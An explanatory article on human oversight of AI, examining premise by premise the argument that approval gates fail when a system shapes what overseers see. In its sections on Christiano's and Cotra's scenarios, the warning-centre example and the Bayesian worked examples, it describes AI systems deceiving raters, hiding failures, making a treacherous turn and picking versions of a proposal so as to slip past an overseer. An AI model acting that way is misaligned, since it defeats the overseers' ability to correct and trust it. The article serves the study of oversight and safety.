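# Human oversight of AI systems that could deceive or persuade their overseers

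## Human oversight and why it is relied on

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can watch what the system does and have the authority to change, refuse or stop it. Legislators often require it where a wrong decision could deprive someone of a benefit, a diagnosis or their liberty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of every system that the Act classes as high-risk. Proposals for keeping more capable AI systems safe also often require a person's approval before the system does anything serious. According to one argument from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, this approval stops being a safeguard once the system can predict its overseers and influence what they see or believe.

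### Who oversees, when, and with what powers

An overseer is a person with the authority to approve, reject or stop what an AI system does. Usually several people share the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist on duty can overrule the software about one patient. A senior radiologist audits decisions afterwards, a clinical safety officer watches for a slow decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The patient has none of these powers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the people affected by a system from whoever delegates the task to it and from the operator who approves or monitors on the delegator's behalf. According to the paper, affected people need separate channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

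People can oversee an AI system at every stage from design to review after use. During design, they decide what the system may do at all. Sometimes they can't intervene any later. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that a self-driving car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it, so people have to set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. During training, people supply examples and ratings that shape the system's behaviour. Before a particular action, a person may have to authorise it. While the system runs, someone may watch and interrupt it. Afterwards, reviewers can read the logs, reverse a decision and demand changes. Most policy language calls all of this oversight, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures before or during use that prevent failures, and reserves "oversight"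 for governance and for review after the event.

An overseer needs more than formal authority to be effective. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person who intervenes also needs the relevant skill, the willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation and an action that would help in the time left. First, though, the signs of trouble must be available to the overseer, who must notice them and read them correctly. Increasingly, the AI system itself provides those signs.

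### Approval as a gate and approval as a training signal

A human in the loop must authorise a given action before the system can take it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by default and can interrupt it. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch, and illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation levels by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto. On the scale, this is one more step towards autonomy, but it changes the person's causal role, because an overseer who falls asleep blocks the action at level five and lets it through at level six.

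Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for people on the loop who are prepared and positioned to intervene. They argue that a clerk who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop but oversees nothing. Under the broader definition above, the clerk is an overseer because they hold the authority, whether or not they use it well.

Many approval gates come at the end of a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information and recommends options to a person who decides. Manheim and Homewood use the term only where the human always makes the substantive decision. Where the human's role is to approve what the computer has already decided, they see an automated process with a "veneer of human oversight". The same software can fit either description, depending on how much time the user has that day.

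Computer scientists also use "human in the loop" for people who help train a system. Baum and Laux note that the phrase covers both a manager who can override an algorithm's hiring recommendation and an annotator who labels examples from which a system learns. The manager's approval is a gate that determines whether one action goes ahead, without changing the system. Approval from the annotator is a training signal, so it changes how the system behaves in future but doesn't block any particular action.

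The best-known method of learning from human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or score a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those scores, and they then adjust the original model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. Manheim and Homewood classify this as a form of control that developers put in place before deployment. The trained model may still be able to produce unacceptable outputs, though it ordinarily doesn't, and a user can undo this restraint by training it further. The method rewards whatever raters rate highly, so a false answer that convinces them scores as high as a true one.

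If a company stores its staff's approvals and later trains the system on them, each decision both determines whether a proposal goes ahead and teaches the system which proposals get approved.

### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but there are other causes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research list plain malfunctions alongside misalignment, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI system gains it.

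Loss of control has no single agreed definition. Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that even the two most widely backed definitions differ. The International AI Safety Report's definition implies that people have no clear way to regain control. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), focuses on the operator, who can no longer prevent or constrain unintended outcomes or return the system to a safe state.

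All of these definitions depend on what people are able to do. They fit a system that breaks out of its restraints or that nobody can switch off. They fit less well when an operator had a working button to refuse but approved because nothing on the screen gave a reason to refuse. It is unclear whether that operator has lost control.

Approval gates are appealing because they can prevent harm without anyone having to solve the problem of giving an AI system the right aims. A misaligned system behind a working gate can propose harmful actions but cannot carry them out. This works as long as the person approving the actions can tell bad proposals from good ones.

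### What a human check is supposed to provide

Policymakers put people into decision processes for many reasons, and they rarely state which. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine, including slowing a process down, respecting the dignity of the people it affects and preserving jobs. The three that matter most for the safety argument are catching errors, making somebody answerable and giving the decision legitimacy.

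People usually think of human oversight as a way to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud. Without any human involvement, MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, charged people with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these automated determinations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. This suggests that human review helped a great deal but still let through many false accusations, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

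The makers of clinical decision-support software typically present it as information for a physician to weigh, which leaves the physician with the authority and the legal liability. Crootof and colleagues accept this when the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, but the law can still blame a person who lacks them. They call such a person a "liability sponge", a term borrowed from M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang, because he or she takes on responsibility for an outcome that he or she had no real means of changing.

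Legitimacy depends on whether someone with proper authority made a decision, can give reasons for it to the people it binds and will hear their objections. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) distinguishes legitimacy from safety. A system may classify every benefit claim correctly while claimants have no way to challenge the rule, so more reliable AI would not remove the need for human review and recourse. Some evidence suggests that a person's presence affects how legitimate a decision seems. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which perceived legitimacy fell as AI took a larger part in a legal decision, although the origin of the data mattered far more to people than who or what decided. Crootof and colleagues infer that a human could make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the reasons given are accurate.

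Human oversight can serve some of these purposes and fail at others in the same case. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool that caseworkers use in deciding who is eligible for benefits. According to the public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. One participant in the study objected that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers work. They may be short of time, and agreeing with Avola takes less work, because a caseworker who departs from its recommendation may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. In one scenario from the study, the citizen's record is out of date and the caseworker fails to notice. If an eligible person loses the benefit as a result, the decision still has a responsible official behind it, who followed a lawful procedure, can state reasons and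 may have left an appeal open. Oversight has then provided responsibility and legitimacy, which in a decent agency are more than show, but has not caught the error.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms with research on how people use such tools. Green reads the large majority of that research as suggesting that people cannot reliably perform the checks these policies require. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green concludes that the policies give false reassurance, because they legitimise flawed tools and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to front-line staff. His evidence comes from settings such as courts and welfare offices, where the tools were often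 risk scores, and it is weak evidence of how a well-trained specialist with ample time would do. It does not depend on the software deceiving anyone, so error detection is already the weakest of the three purposes of oversight when the software makes ordinary errors.

### The duty officer at the warning centre

A fictional national warning centre illustrates this dependence. The centre watches day and night for sudden dangers, such as a missile launch, and alerts the people who must respond. Sensors, field stations and partner agencies send it far more reports than one person can read. An AI system ranks the reports, summarises the highest-ranked ones and recommends a response, such as raising the alert level or ending an earlier alert. No recommendation takes effect until the duty officer approves it. The system is a decision-support system, the officer is a human in the loop, and the approval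 is a gate.

Some of what the officer knows comes only through the system:

- which reports appear at the top of the screen, and which stay out of sight;
- the wording of the summary, including its omissions;
- whether several reports appear as one event or as unrelated ones;
- the estimates of confidence and of the time left to decide;
- the recommended response, and any alternatives listed beside it.

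Other things reach the officer by different routes:

- telephone calls to field stations and neighbouring centres;
- one sensor display that does not pass through the AI system;
- the colleague at the next desk, and the handover from the previous shift;
- standing orders, training and experience;
- the day's news and weather.

The original reports fall somewhere in between. The officer may open any of them, but with a few minutes to decide will open only a handful, and the system's ranking largely determines which. The officer can also approve or refuse only what the system recommends, so if it ranks a genuine warning two-hundredth, the officer receives no recommendation to act on it.

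A person's judgment of a system is independent, as the term is used here, if the system has neither supplied nor shaped the evidence and reasoning behind it. Baum and Laux's related test is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means. The duty officer could, in principle, call a field station to confirm or refute a report, but needs a reason to make that call rather than another, and such reasons usually come from the summary. Experience may not be fully independent of the system either. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who oversees an early-warning system and whose sense of what a dangerous patient looks like has gradually come to follow the system's predictions. This influence persists even when the clinician overrides the system.

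Operators can go wrong in this way even without AI. In 1979, staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took actions that uncovered the reactor core. As Crootof and colleagues recount, an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. The staff had full authority over the plant, but they misunderstood its condition, even though no one had set out to mislead them.

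The duty officer has the same kind of authority, but gets most of the information about the situation from the AI system. The officer's approval will make a named person responsible for the alert and give it weight with those who must act on it. It is less clear whether the officer will also catch a fault in the system's own account of events.

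## The argument that human approval fails, premise by premise

Alignment researchers have argued for more than twenty years that dependence like the duty officer's can make approval worthless. Their versions differ, but the argument comes down to five premises:

1. The overseer's verdict depends on the evidence they have and on how they weigh it.
2. The system influences enough of that evidence, or of the weighing, to change the verdict.
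3. The system can predict which influence will change it.
4. The system tends to obtain approval even for actions that do not deserve it.
5. Nobody and nothing else corrects the overseer before the action takes effect.

If all five hold in a given case, the overseer approves whether or not the action is safe.

Suppose the system at the warning centre recommends ending an alert that people still need. The officer would refuse after reading one field station's report of fresh activity, but the system determines how high that report ranks and how the summary describes it. The system has adapted to thousands of earlier decisions, in which officers rarely read past the first ten reports and rarely questioned an explanation that blamed a faulty sensor. Its training has also made it more likely to produce whatever gets its recommendations approved. The field station doesn't call, the supervisor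 won't read the logs until Monday, and the officer ends the alert. The officer would have seen much the same screen and made the same decision if the danger had really passed.

An overseer model is whatever in the system lets it predict how an overseer will respond. It need not be conscious or explicit; a ranking rule that has adjusted to the officers' reading habits is enough.

The conclusion applies only when all five premises hold. On another night there may be nothing wrong with the system, or the field station may call, and then the officer's approval may be a good sign that the action is safe.

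### What kind of claim each premise makes

The first premise is nearly true by definition, because judging a proposal means letting evidence affect the answer. An overseer who refused every proposal, or tossed a coin, could not be influenced but would not be judging anything. At the warning centre, an officer who refused every recommendation would also keep real warnings from the people who need them.

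The other four premises are empirical, and whether they hold varies between installations, so the argument has to be assessed separately for each one. How much the system influences depends on which information passes through it. How well it can predict overseers depends on its general capability and on how much it has learned about them. Its tendency to obtain undeserved approval depends largely on its training, and the chance of correction depends on the organisation around it.

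Each empirical premise can also be partly true. If the officer has a sensor display that the system doesn't control, the system can change the verdict only when the display is blank or ambiguous. If the system's predictions are sometimes wrong, some attempts to win approval will fail, and a failed attempt may alert the staff. If the system seldom wins undeserved approval, most approved actions are good, and approval is still some evidence that an action is good, though how strong depends on the probabilities. Late correction still helps with actions that people can reverse.

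Multiplying these fractions together as if they were independent would be a mistake. A system that makes errors at random presents bad proposals to alert and tired officers alike, but one that predicts its overseers may produce them only when the officer is tired, the display is blank and the field station is off the air. Even if each condition held on only one night in ten, nearly every bad proposal could still get through.

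Refuting a premise doesn't show that approval works. If all five premises hold, approval fails, but it can also fail without them. For example, the risk scores in Green's review did not predict how their users would react, yet people still checked them unreliably.

### The gatekeeper who only has to refuse

An early version of the dispute was about whether programmers could contain an advanced AI by keeping it on sealed hardware, with one channel through which it could talk to them, until they were convinced that it was safe. The objection was that an AI much more intelligent than they were would simply convince them. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter with a game. He would play the AI in a private online chat lasting at least two hours, and someone who believed they could always say no would play the gatekeeper. He promised Nathan Russell $10 in March, and David McFadzean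 $20 in July, if they kept him in.

Both let him out, according to *AI-Box Experiment*, a page on a personal website. The page also reports that people later offered him up to $5,000 if he could persuade them. According to the page, he played three more games, winning one and losing two.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players agreed never to reveal what they had said, so outsiders can't tell what worked or whether another gatekeeper would have resisted it. Yudkowsky played the AI in all five games, and his policy was to play only against people who said they could not imagine giving in. The games suggest that such confidence can be misplaced. They don't show how often gatekeepers fail, and because a human played the AI, they are weak evidence of what a machine could do.

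The rules, which he wrote after the second game, are more useful than the scores because they guarantee several of the premises. The AI player supplies the results of every test. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the gatekeeper sees, and if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may announce one and under the rules it works. The gatekeeper therefore has no independent evidence about the AI. The gatekeeper also cannot talk to friends during the game, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think it over, the AI player can type that a week has passed. The rules thus give the AI player influence over the evidence and exclude outside correction, and the AI player wants to get out, so the main open question is whether that player can persuade the gatekeeper.

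The rules favour the gatekeeper in one respect, since they allow resistance by bad logic or plain refusal. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a similar game, would decide beforehand to meet every offer with the same refusal, and expects two boring hours. This probably works well in a game, where the gatekeeper loses nothing by keeping the AI locked up, but it wouldn't work for an overseer who has to use the system's output. An objection to the rules in the same discussion is that a real gatekeeper could sleep on the question and consult other people.

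The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a device that would obviously let a real AI escape, the game continues. Most approval gates are more like accepting the blueprint than releasing the AI, since the overseer approves a particular action without fully understanding what it will do. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a judge to decide whether the gatekeeper had accepted such a Trojan horse, or with a committee of gatekeepers, but he left others to try them.

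### From one conversation to a training process

Later versions of the argument don't depend on a locked box or a brilliant talker. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts with someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. That person can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a good model of Bob's behaviour and search it for an action that will win his vote. Helping Bob find out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help has succeeded. Christiano thinks machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for reaching any goal that people can measure.

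If we treat Bob as an overseer and his vote as an approval, the same search supports two of the premises. It finds what gets the overseer to approve and keeps it, without anyone having to give the system a motive to deceive.

Christiano expects the damage to build up slowly. His examples include law enforcement that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel secure. Preventing crime would achieve both, but so would hiding failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such tricks and improve the measurements, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to do this without automated help, which has the same weakness.

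Christiano's second scenario concerns systems that seek influence for themselves. Training rewards them as much as it rewards well-intentioned systems, since good performance is an effective way to gain influence. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting it. He says anyone who wants to suppress such behaviour needs an epistemic advantage, meaning they must know or understand something the system doesn't. An influence-seeking system would make itself useful for as long as people could recover from its misbehaviour and would stop when they no longer could, a change that alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. If such a turn is possible, overseers can learn little from a long record of well-deserved approvals about how the system will behave once they can no longer stop it.

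*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how human ratings could produce such a system. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks and rewards it partly according to human feedback. Alex becomes a skilled planner and acquires what she calls situational awareness, which includes understanding how its training works and how its designers think. Its raters make systematic mistakes, so a deceptive answer sometimes receives more reward than an honest one. Training then pushes Alex to look safe at all times and to mislead its raters whenever doing so increases its reward. If Magma catches Alex trying to seize control and penalises the attempt, the penalty is likely to make Alex wait for a better opportunity.

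The story shows how training an AI on human approval can make that approval a less reliable way to decide what the AI may do, since Alex learns from each penalty what its raters can catch.

Cotra concludes that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, human feedback keeps working as a training method while the models grow, and developers take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She finds the second assumption plausible and adopts the other two as a starting point for discussing prevention rather than as predictions.

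The fact that some deceptive answers earn higher ratings doesn't mean a model will learn to pursue high ratings by any means. Raters reward honesty on tasks where they can check the answer, and a model might carry honest habits over to tasks where they can't. Christiano also sees some hope in the way training modifies successful systems a little at a time. A system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. Reasoning about incentives alone can't settle which of these will happen, which is why the experiments on deception matter.

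### Whether the system must intend to deceive

Alex misleads people knowingly. Someone who doubts that an AI system can have intentions, or that training would produce these, may reject the fourth premise.

But selection for approval can produce the same tendency without any intention. Suppose the warning centre's supplier updates the system every month and keeps the changes that raise the officers' approval rate. Officers approve short, confident summaries more readily than summaries full of qualifications, so the qualifications gradually disappear. After a year, the officers overestimate how certain the reports are. Deception here means systematically causing false beliefs in someone because this serves the outcome that the system pursues or that its training rewarded. By this definition, the system deceives the officers without having planned to.

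Human approval can also fail when overseers hold no false beliefs. Accurate statements in a well-chosen order can win approval for a bad proposal. Training may select for that order, or developers may do so when they compare several versions of a system and deploy the one people like best. An inspector might then find no plan to manipulate anyone in the finished system. Even if an AI company completely eliminated deception, overseers could still approve a plan they later regret because it leaves out something they care about but didn't think to mention.

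In a more radical version of the argument, the system takes no account of its overseers and has no need to deceive them, just as a firm draining a marsh doesn't need to outwit the frogs. A very capable system might carry out a large project that happens to be deadly for people, and an overseer who could read all its thoughts would find no hostile ones. To recognize the danger, the overseer would have to work out the consequences of a complicated plan without help.

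Alignment researchers disagree about how likely this is. People look out for danger and stop projects that alarm them. They can ask the system, as often as they like, whether they would be happy with the results of its proposals. A system that could manage such a project could probably answer correctly, so a wrong answer would suggest that it was deliberately avoiding their objections. Many easy, direct plans would also reveal the danger. If a system consistently avoids those plans, something in it or its training must reflect what people would notice.

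Those who expect harm without deception have two replies to this. First, a system's answers to questions may have little connection with the predictions it uses in planning, because it is hard to train a system to translate those predictions into answers. Second, people ask only about consequences that occur to them. A plan could have effects that nobody would notice until much later, and the system would have no reason to avoid or hide them.

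Much of this disagreement is about how much more the system understands than its overseers do. If the gap is moderate, they can probably still think of the important questions, and a harmful plan would have to get past those questions. If the gap is very large, they may not know what to ask. With either gap, approval can also fail when the harm is purely a side effect. The overseer then approves because nobody has explained the danger, which can happen even if the system neither predicted nor sought that approval.

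The fourth premise can therefore hold without intent. Intent matters more when overseers change their methods. If the summaries have merely adapted to last year's checks, a new check, such as a phone call to a randomly chosen field station, will probably expose them. A system that plans around its overseers might anticipate the call, or propose something risky only when the phone lines are down.

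### Whether correction comes in time

The fifth premise may be the easiest to doubt. Other people are watching, and lies tend to come out.

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* includes an imagined case in which AI systems write reports on new algorithms and use faked data to make them look better than the old ones. People adopt some of the algorithms and use them for a while before unexpected behaviour leads someone to investigate and uncover the truth. Discovering the deception after approval may be good enough if users can simply go back to the old algorithm, but not if the system has persuaded a duty officer to end a missile alert. Whether correction comes in time depends on how quickly an action does its damage, whether anyone can undo it, and how watchful other people are.

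In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman raised the case of a system that takes control of the cameras people use to judge its work. He quoted Christiano's earlier point that it is often much easier to control what sensors show than to improve the world they observe. Christiano replied that most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognise and training could then penalise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but "quite late", and his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano, one of the main contributors to the argument, therefore did not expect its last premise to hold by default, at least for crude tampering.

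His reply works only if the weaker AI is on the overseers' side and somebody acts on what it reports. It also works better for a series of decisions than for a single one. A system that tries the same trick a hundred times will probably leave a hint somewhere, but one that needs only a single approval for an irreversible action may leave no hint until it is too late.

### The comparison with human employees

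Organisations already oversee people who lie, such as traders who conceal losses and contractors who inflate their bills. These people often know exactly what their managers look at, and they want approval whether or not they deserve it. The first four premises describe them fairly well. If the argument were sound, it seems that no manager's approval would mean anything, yet organisations function.

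They do so mainly because the fifth premise is usually false of them. A signature is seldom the only check on a dishonest employee. Accountants compare records, colleagues notice odd behaviour, customers complain and courts punish. Where these checks are missing and the employee also controls the records, the signature is worth little, and some frauds last for years as a result. So the argument doesn't prove too much, because it leads to the right conclusion about people too.

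A better version of the objection is that AI systems will work inside the same organisations and under the same checks as human employees, so they would need exceptional skill to do serious harm. Google DeepMind used this reasoning in a public safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind intended this one to show that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. A misaligned AI under comparable oversight would therefore need the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation. DeepMind tested the model for both and concluded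 that it had neither to the required degree.

This approach has considerable merit. It requires only enough oversight that a system must be very skilled to get past it, and developers can test for that skill. An AI system is also easier to oversee than a person in some ways. Its developers can record everything it outputs, put it in the same tempting situation hundreds of times and cut off its access immediately. No employer can do all of this with an employee, and none of it requires the AI's psychology to resemble a human's.

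*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety case's central comparison as "an intuitive analogy" rather than a claim with substantial evidence. The review took a team of six about four person-months, with limited help from DeepMind. In a diagram of the argument, DeepMind had labelled the evidence for the claim about human employees "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in DeepMind's paper, only a short paragraph that asserted the historical record.

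They identify three things that would have to be true for the comparison to work:

- ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders;
- organisations will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees;
- AI systems resemble people in the respects that matter for oversight.

The reviewers dispute the historical claim by citing cases in which one accepted change did enormous damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

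These examples support less than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, so they don't show how often a malicious employee gets past ordinary oversight. Knight Capital also lost less than the billion dollars that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. But the cases do show that someone with access to the right controls can cause great damage without any stealth if the people or procedures that should stop the change fail to do so. That is enough to cast doubt on the inference that an AI would need exceptional stealth.

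One of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios is close to the approval argument. A coding assistant at Google changes some settings, passes the automated tests and submits the change with a plausible summary. The human reviewer approves it without seeing that it makes an outage more likely, and normal variation in load later brings down cloud services that airlines and hospitals depend on. Barrett and colleagues list stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary here, so a model could fail every test of stealth and still get approval for a change that should have been rejected.

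The other two conditions are doubtful partly because of problems that DeepMind itself had listed. AI agents may produce more code than people can review, work faster than people can follow, or be so good at a task such as hacking that their overseers don't understand what they have done. Companies may also supervise them less closely than they supervise employees, to save money. The reviewers add that an aware model without much stealth might still talk employees into relaxing their oversight. They also report that models in DeepMind's tests swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 percent of the time.

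The review also has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, a recognised way to counter a developer's bias, but one that tends to find more faults than merits. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They did not observe anyone overseeing the model. They showed that DeepMind had not established the comparison with employees, but it might still hold in a company that supervised its AI systems closely.

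Even in such a company, the usual protection against a dishonest employee might not work against a dishonest AI. A manager who distrusts one person's account can ask someone else, who normally has different information and different interests. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numerical settings that training produces, so Barrett and colleagues warn that many copies could fail in the same way at once. If AI systems also help write the monitoring and logging software, that software may be vulnerable to the same failures. At the warning centre, a cautious officer might call a neighbouring centre before ending an alert. If that centre uses the same model, its officer may have read the same mistaken summary, and the two officers will take their agreement as confirmation.

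## How much approval is worth when judgment is not independent

Two officers who have read the same mistaken summary may still differ in training, temperament and whom they call. How much their agreement is worth depends on what they share and how often each of them approves a bad proposal. The worked examples below use elementary probability to make this more precise. Their probabilities are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and do not come from any real approval gate.

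### Three kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent in several ways. Reviewers have independence of information when they have separate evidence, independence of error when their mistakes coincide no more often than they would by chance, and independence of influence when the system they are judging cannot change how they see or weigh the case. They can have any one of these without the others.

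People with separate evidence can still be swayed by a common influence. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models voters who each receive a private signal about the true state of the world. The signals are independent given the true state, but an opinion leader's choice still makes the votes correlated. Three officers at the warning centre could be in this position if each phones a different field station and then reads the system's recommendation before deciding. If they tend to defer to the recommendation, the system is their opinion leader, and all three may give the same verdict despite what they heard from the stations.

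People can make the same mistakes even when they don't influence each other. Some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The students wrote 27 programs, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million randomly generated cases.

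Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four of the students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson caution that the result comes from one small application and may not extend to others. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that people who work separately will make independent errors.

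The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never affect one another can still reach correlated verdicts because the same things affect all of them, such as a witness's report, a shared method or a hot and noisy room.

Independence of error can also make oversight seem more reliable than it is. Suppose one reviewer at the warning centre often overlooks faulty sensor readings and another often overlooks outdated maps. The two problems seldom occur together in ordinary reports, so one reviewer usually catches what the other misses. A system that has learned both habits can make a recommendation that rests on both a faulty reading and an outdated map. Even an accurate record of the reviewers' separate mistakes may be a poor guide to how they will judge that recommendation.

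The system's influence can also reach reviewers indirectly. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human oversight as a possible target for attackers and maps the data that flows through it. The AI system sends monitoring data to the overseers, who enter it into support software that returns advice. The overseers' own view and the software's advice therefore both start from data that the AI system supplied. Reports from users reach the overseers by a separate route.

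### Approval as evidence

An approval is evidence that a proposal is safe only if safe proposals get approved more often than unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. If u is the share of proposals that are unsafe, m the chance that the overseer approves an unsafe one and a the chance that the overseer approves a safe one, then

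share of approved proposals that are unsafe = um / (um + (1 − u)a)

In this example, an overseer reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are unsafe, and approves 95 percent of the safe ones. The table shows what happens as the overseer becomes more likely to approve the unsafe ones.

| Chance that an unsafe proposal passes | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
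|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 95% | 855 | 95 | 10% |

In the top row, the overseer's review reduces the risk from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. In the bottom row, the risk is still 10 percent after approval, so approval provides no information about whether an action is safe. Most approved actions are still safe, but only because most proposals were. If every unsafe proposal passed, 10.5 percent of approved proposals would be unsafe, and approval would be very slight evidence that a proposal was unsafe. This could happen if the system expressed honest doubts in its safe proposals but none in its unsafe ones.

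Someone who watched only the approval rate could easily miss the change. The rate rises from 86 percent in the top row to 90.5 and then 95 percent, so a manager might think the system's proposals are getting better.

The result also depends on how often the system's proposals are unsafe. If half of them were, the overseer in the top row would distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones just as well, but 5 percent of the approved proposals would be unsafe instead of 0.6 percent.

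### When the system can choose what to submit

Christiano described a search in which a system tries many messages and keeps the ones that work. This search can raise an unsafe proposal's chance of passing from 5 to 50 percent without the overseer getting any worse.

Suppose the system can present one unsafe plan in N versions, and each version independently has a 5 percent chance of getting past the overseer. The chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^N, which is about 51 percent for 14 versions and 95 percent for 60. If the system can predict the overseer's verdicts, it can submit only a version that will pass, without the overseer ever seeing the others.

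By Bayes' rule, about 5.7 percent of approvals are unsafe with 14 versions, and 10 percent with 60. Approval is therefore worthless with 60 versions, even though the overseer would still refuse 95 out of 100 unsafe versions picked at random. Testing the overseer on randomly picked versions would not reveal the problem.

But the overseer's judgments of the different versions may not be independent. If the overseer refuses because the plan lacks something essential, such as a recent report from the field, rewording the plan won't help. In the extreme case, all versions pass or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 5 percent no matter how many the system tries. An overseer who judges a plan's substance is therefore much harder to get past by trying many versions than one who reacts to its presentation.

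The calculation also assumes that the system predicts verdicts perfectly, but even a rough model of the overseer would help it. Of 1,000 unsafe versions, 50 would pass. If the system's predictions are right 90 percent of the time, both for versions that would pass and for versions that would fail, it correctly picks 45 of those 50 and wrongly picks 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 versions it picks, 32 percent would therefore pass, more than six times the rate for versions chosen at random. The rest would be refused, and repeated refusals may make the staff more cautious.

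An overseer who knows about the selection can be more suspicious, but suspicion doesn't recover the missing information. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a judge and a prosecutor. The judge wants a just verdict, the prosecutor wants a conviction, and both know there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can choose any investigation but has to report its result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent.

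Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to the guilt of all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. Each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and in the model the judge convicts them all. She is right about 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The investigation therefore does not make her verdicts more accurate, even though she reasons correctly and nobody lies to her.

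A decision-support system that chooses which checks to run before it makes a recommendation is in a position similar to the prosecutor's. The duty officer is probably worse off than the judge, because the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

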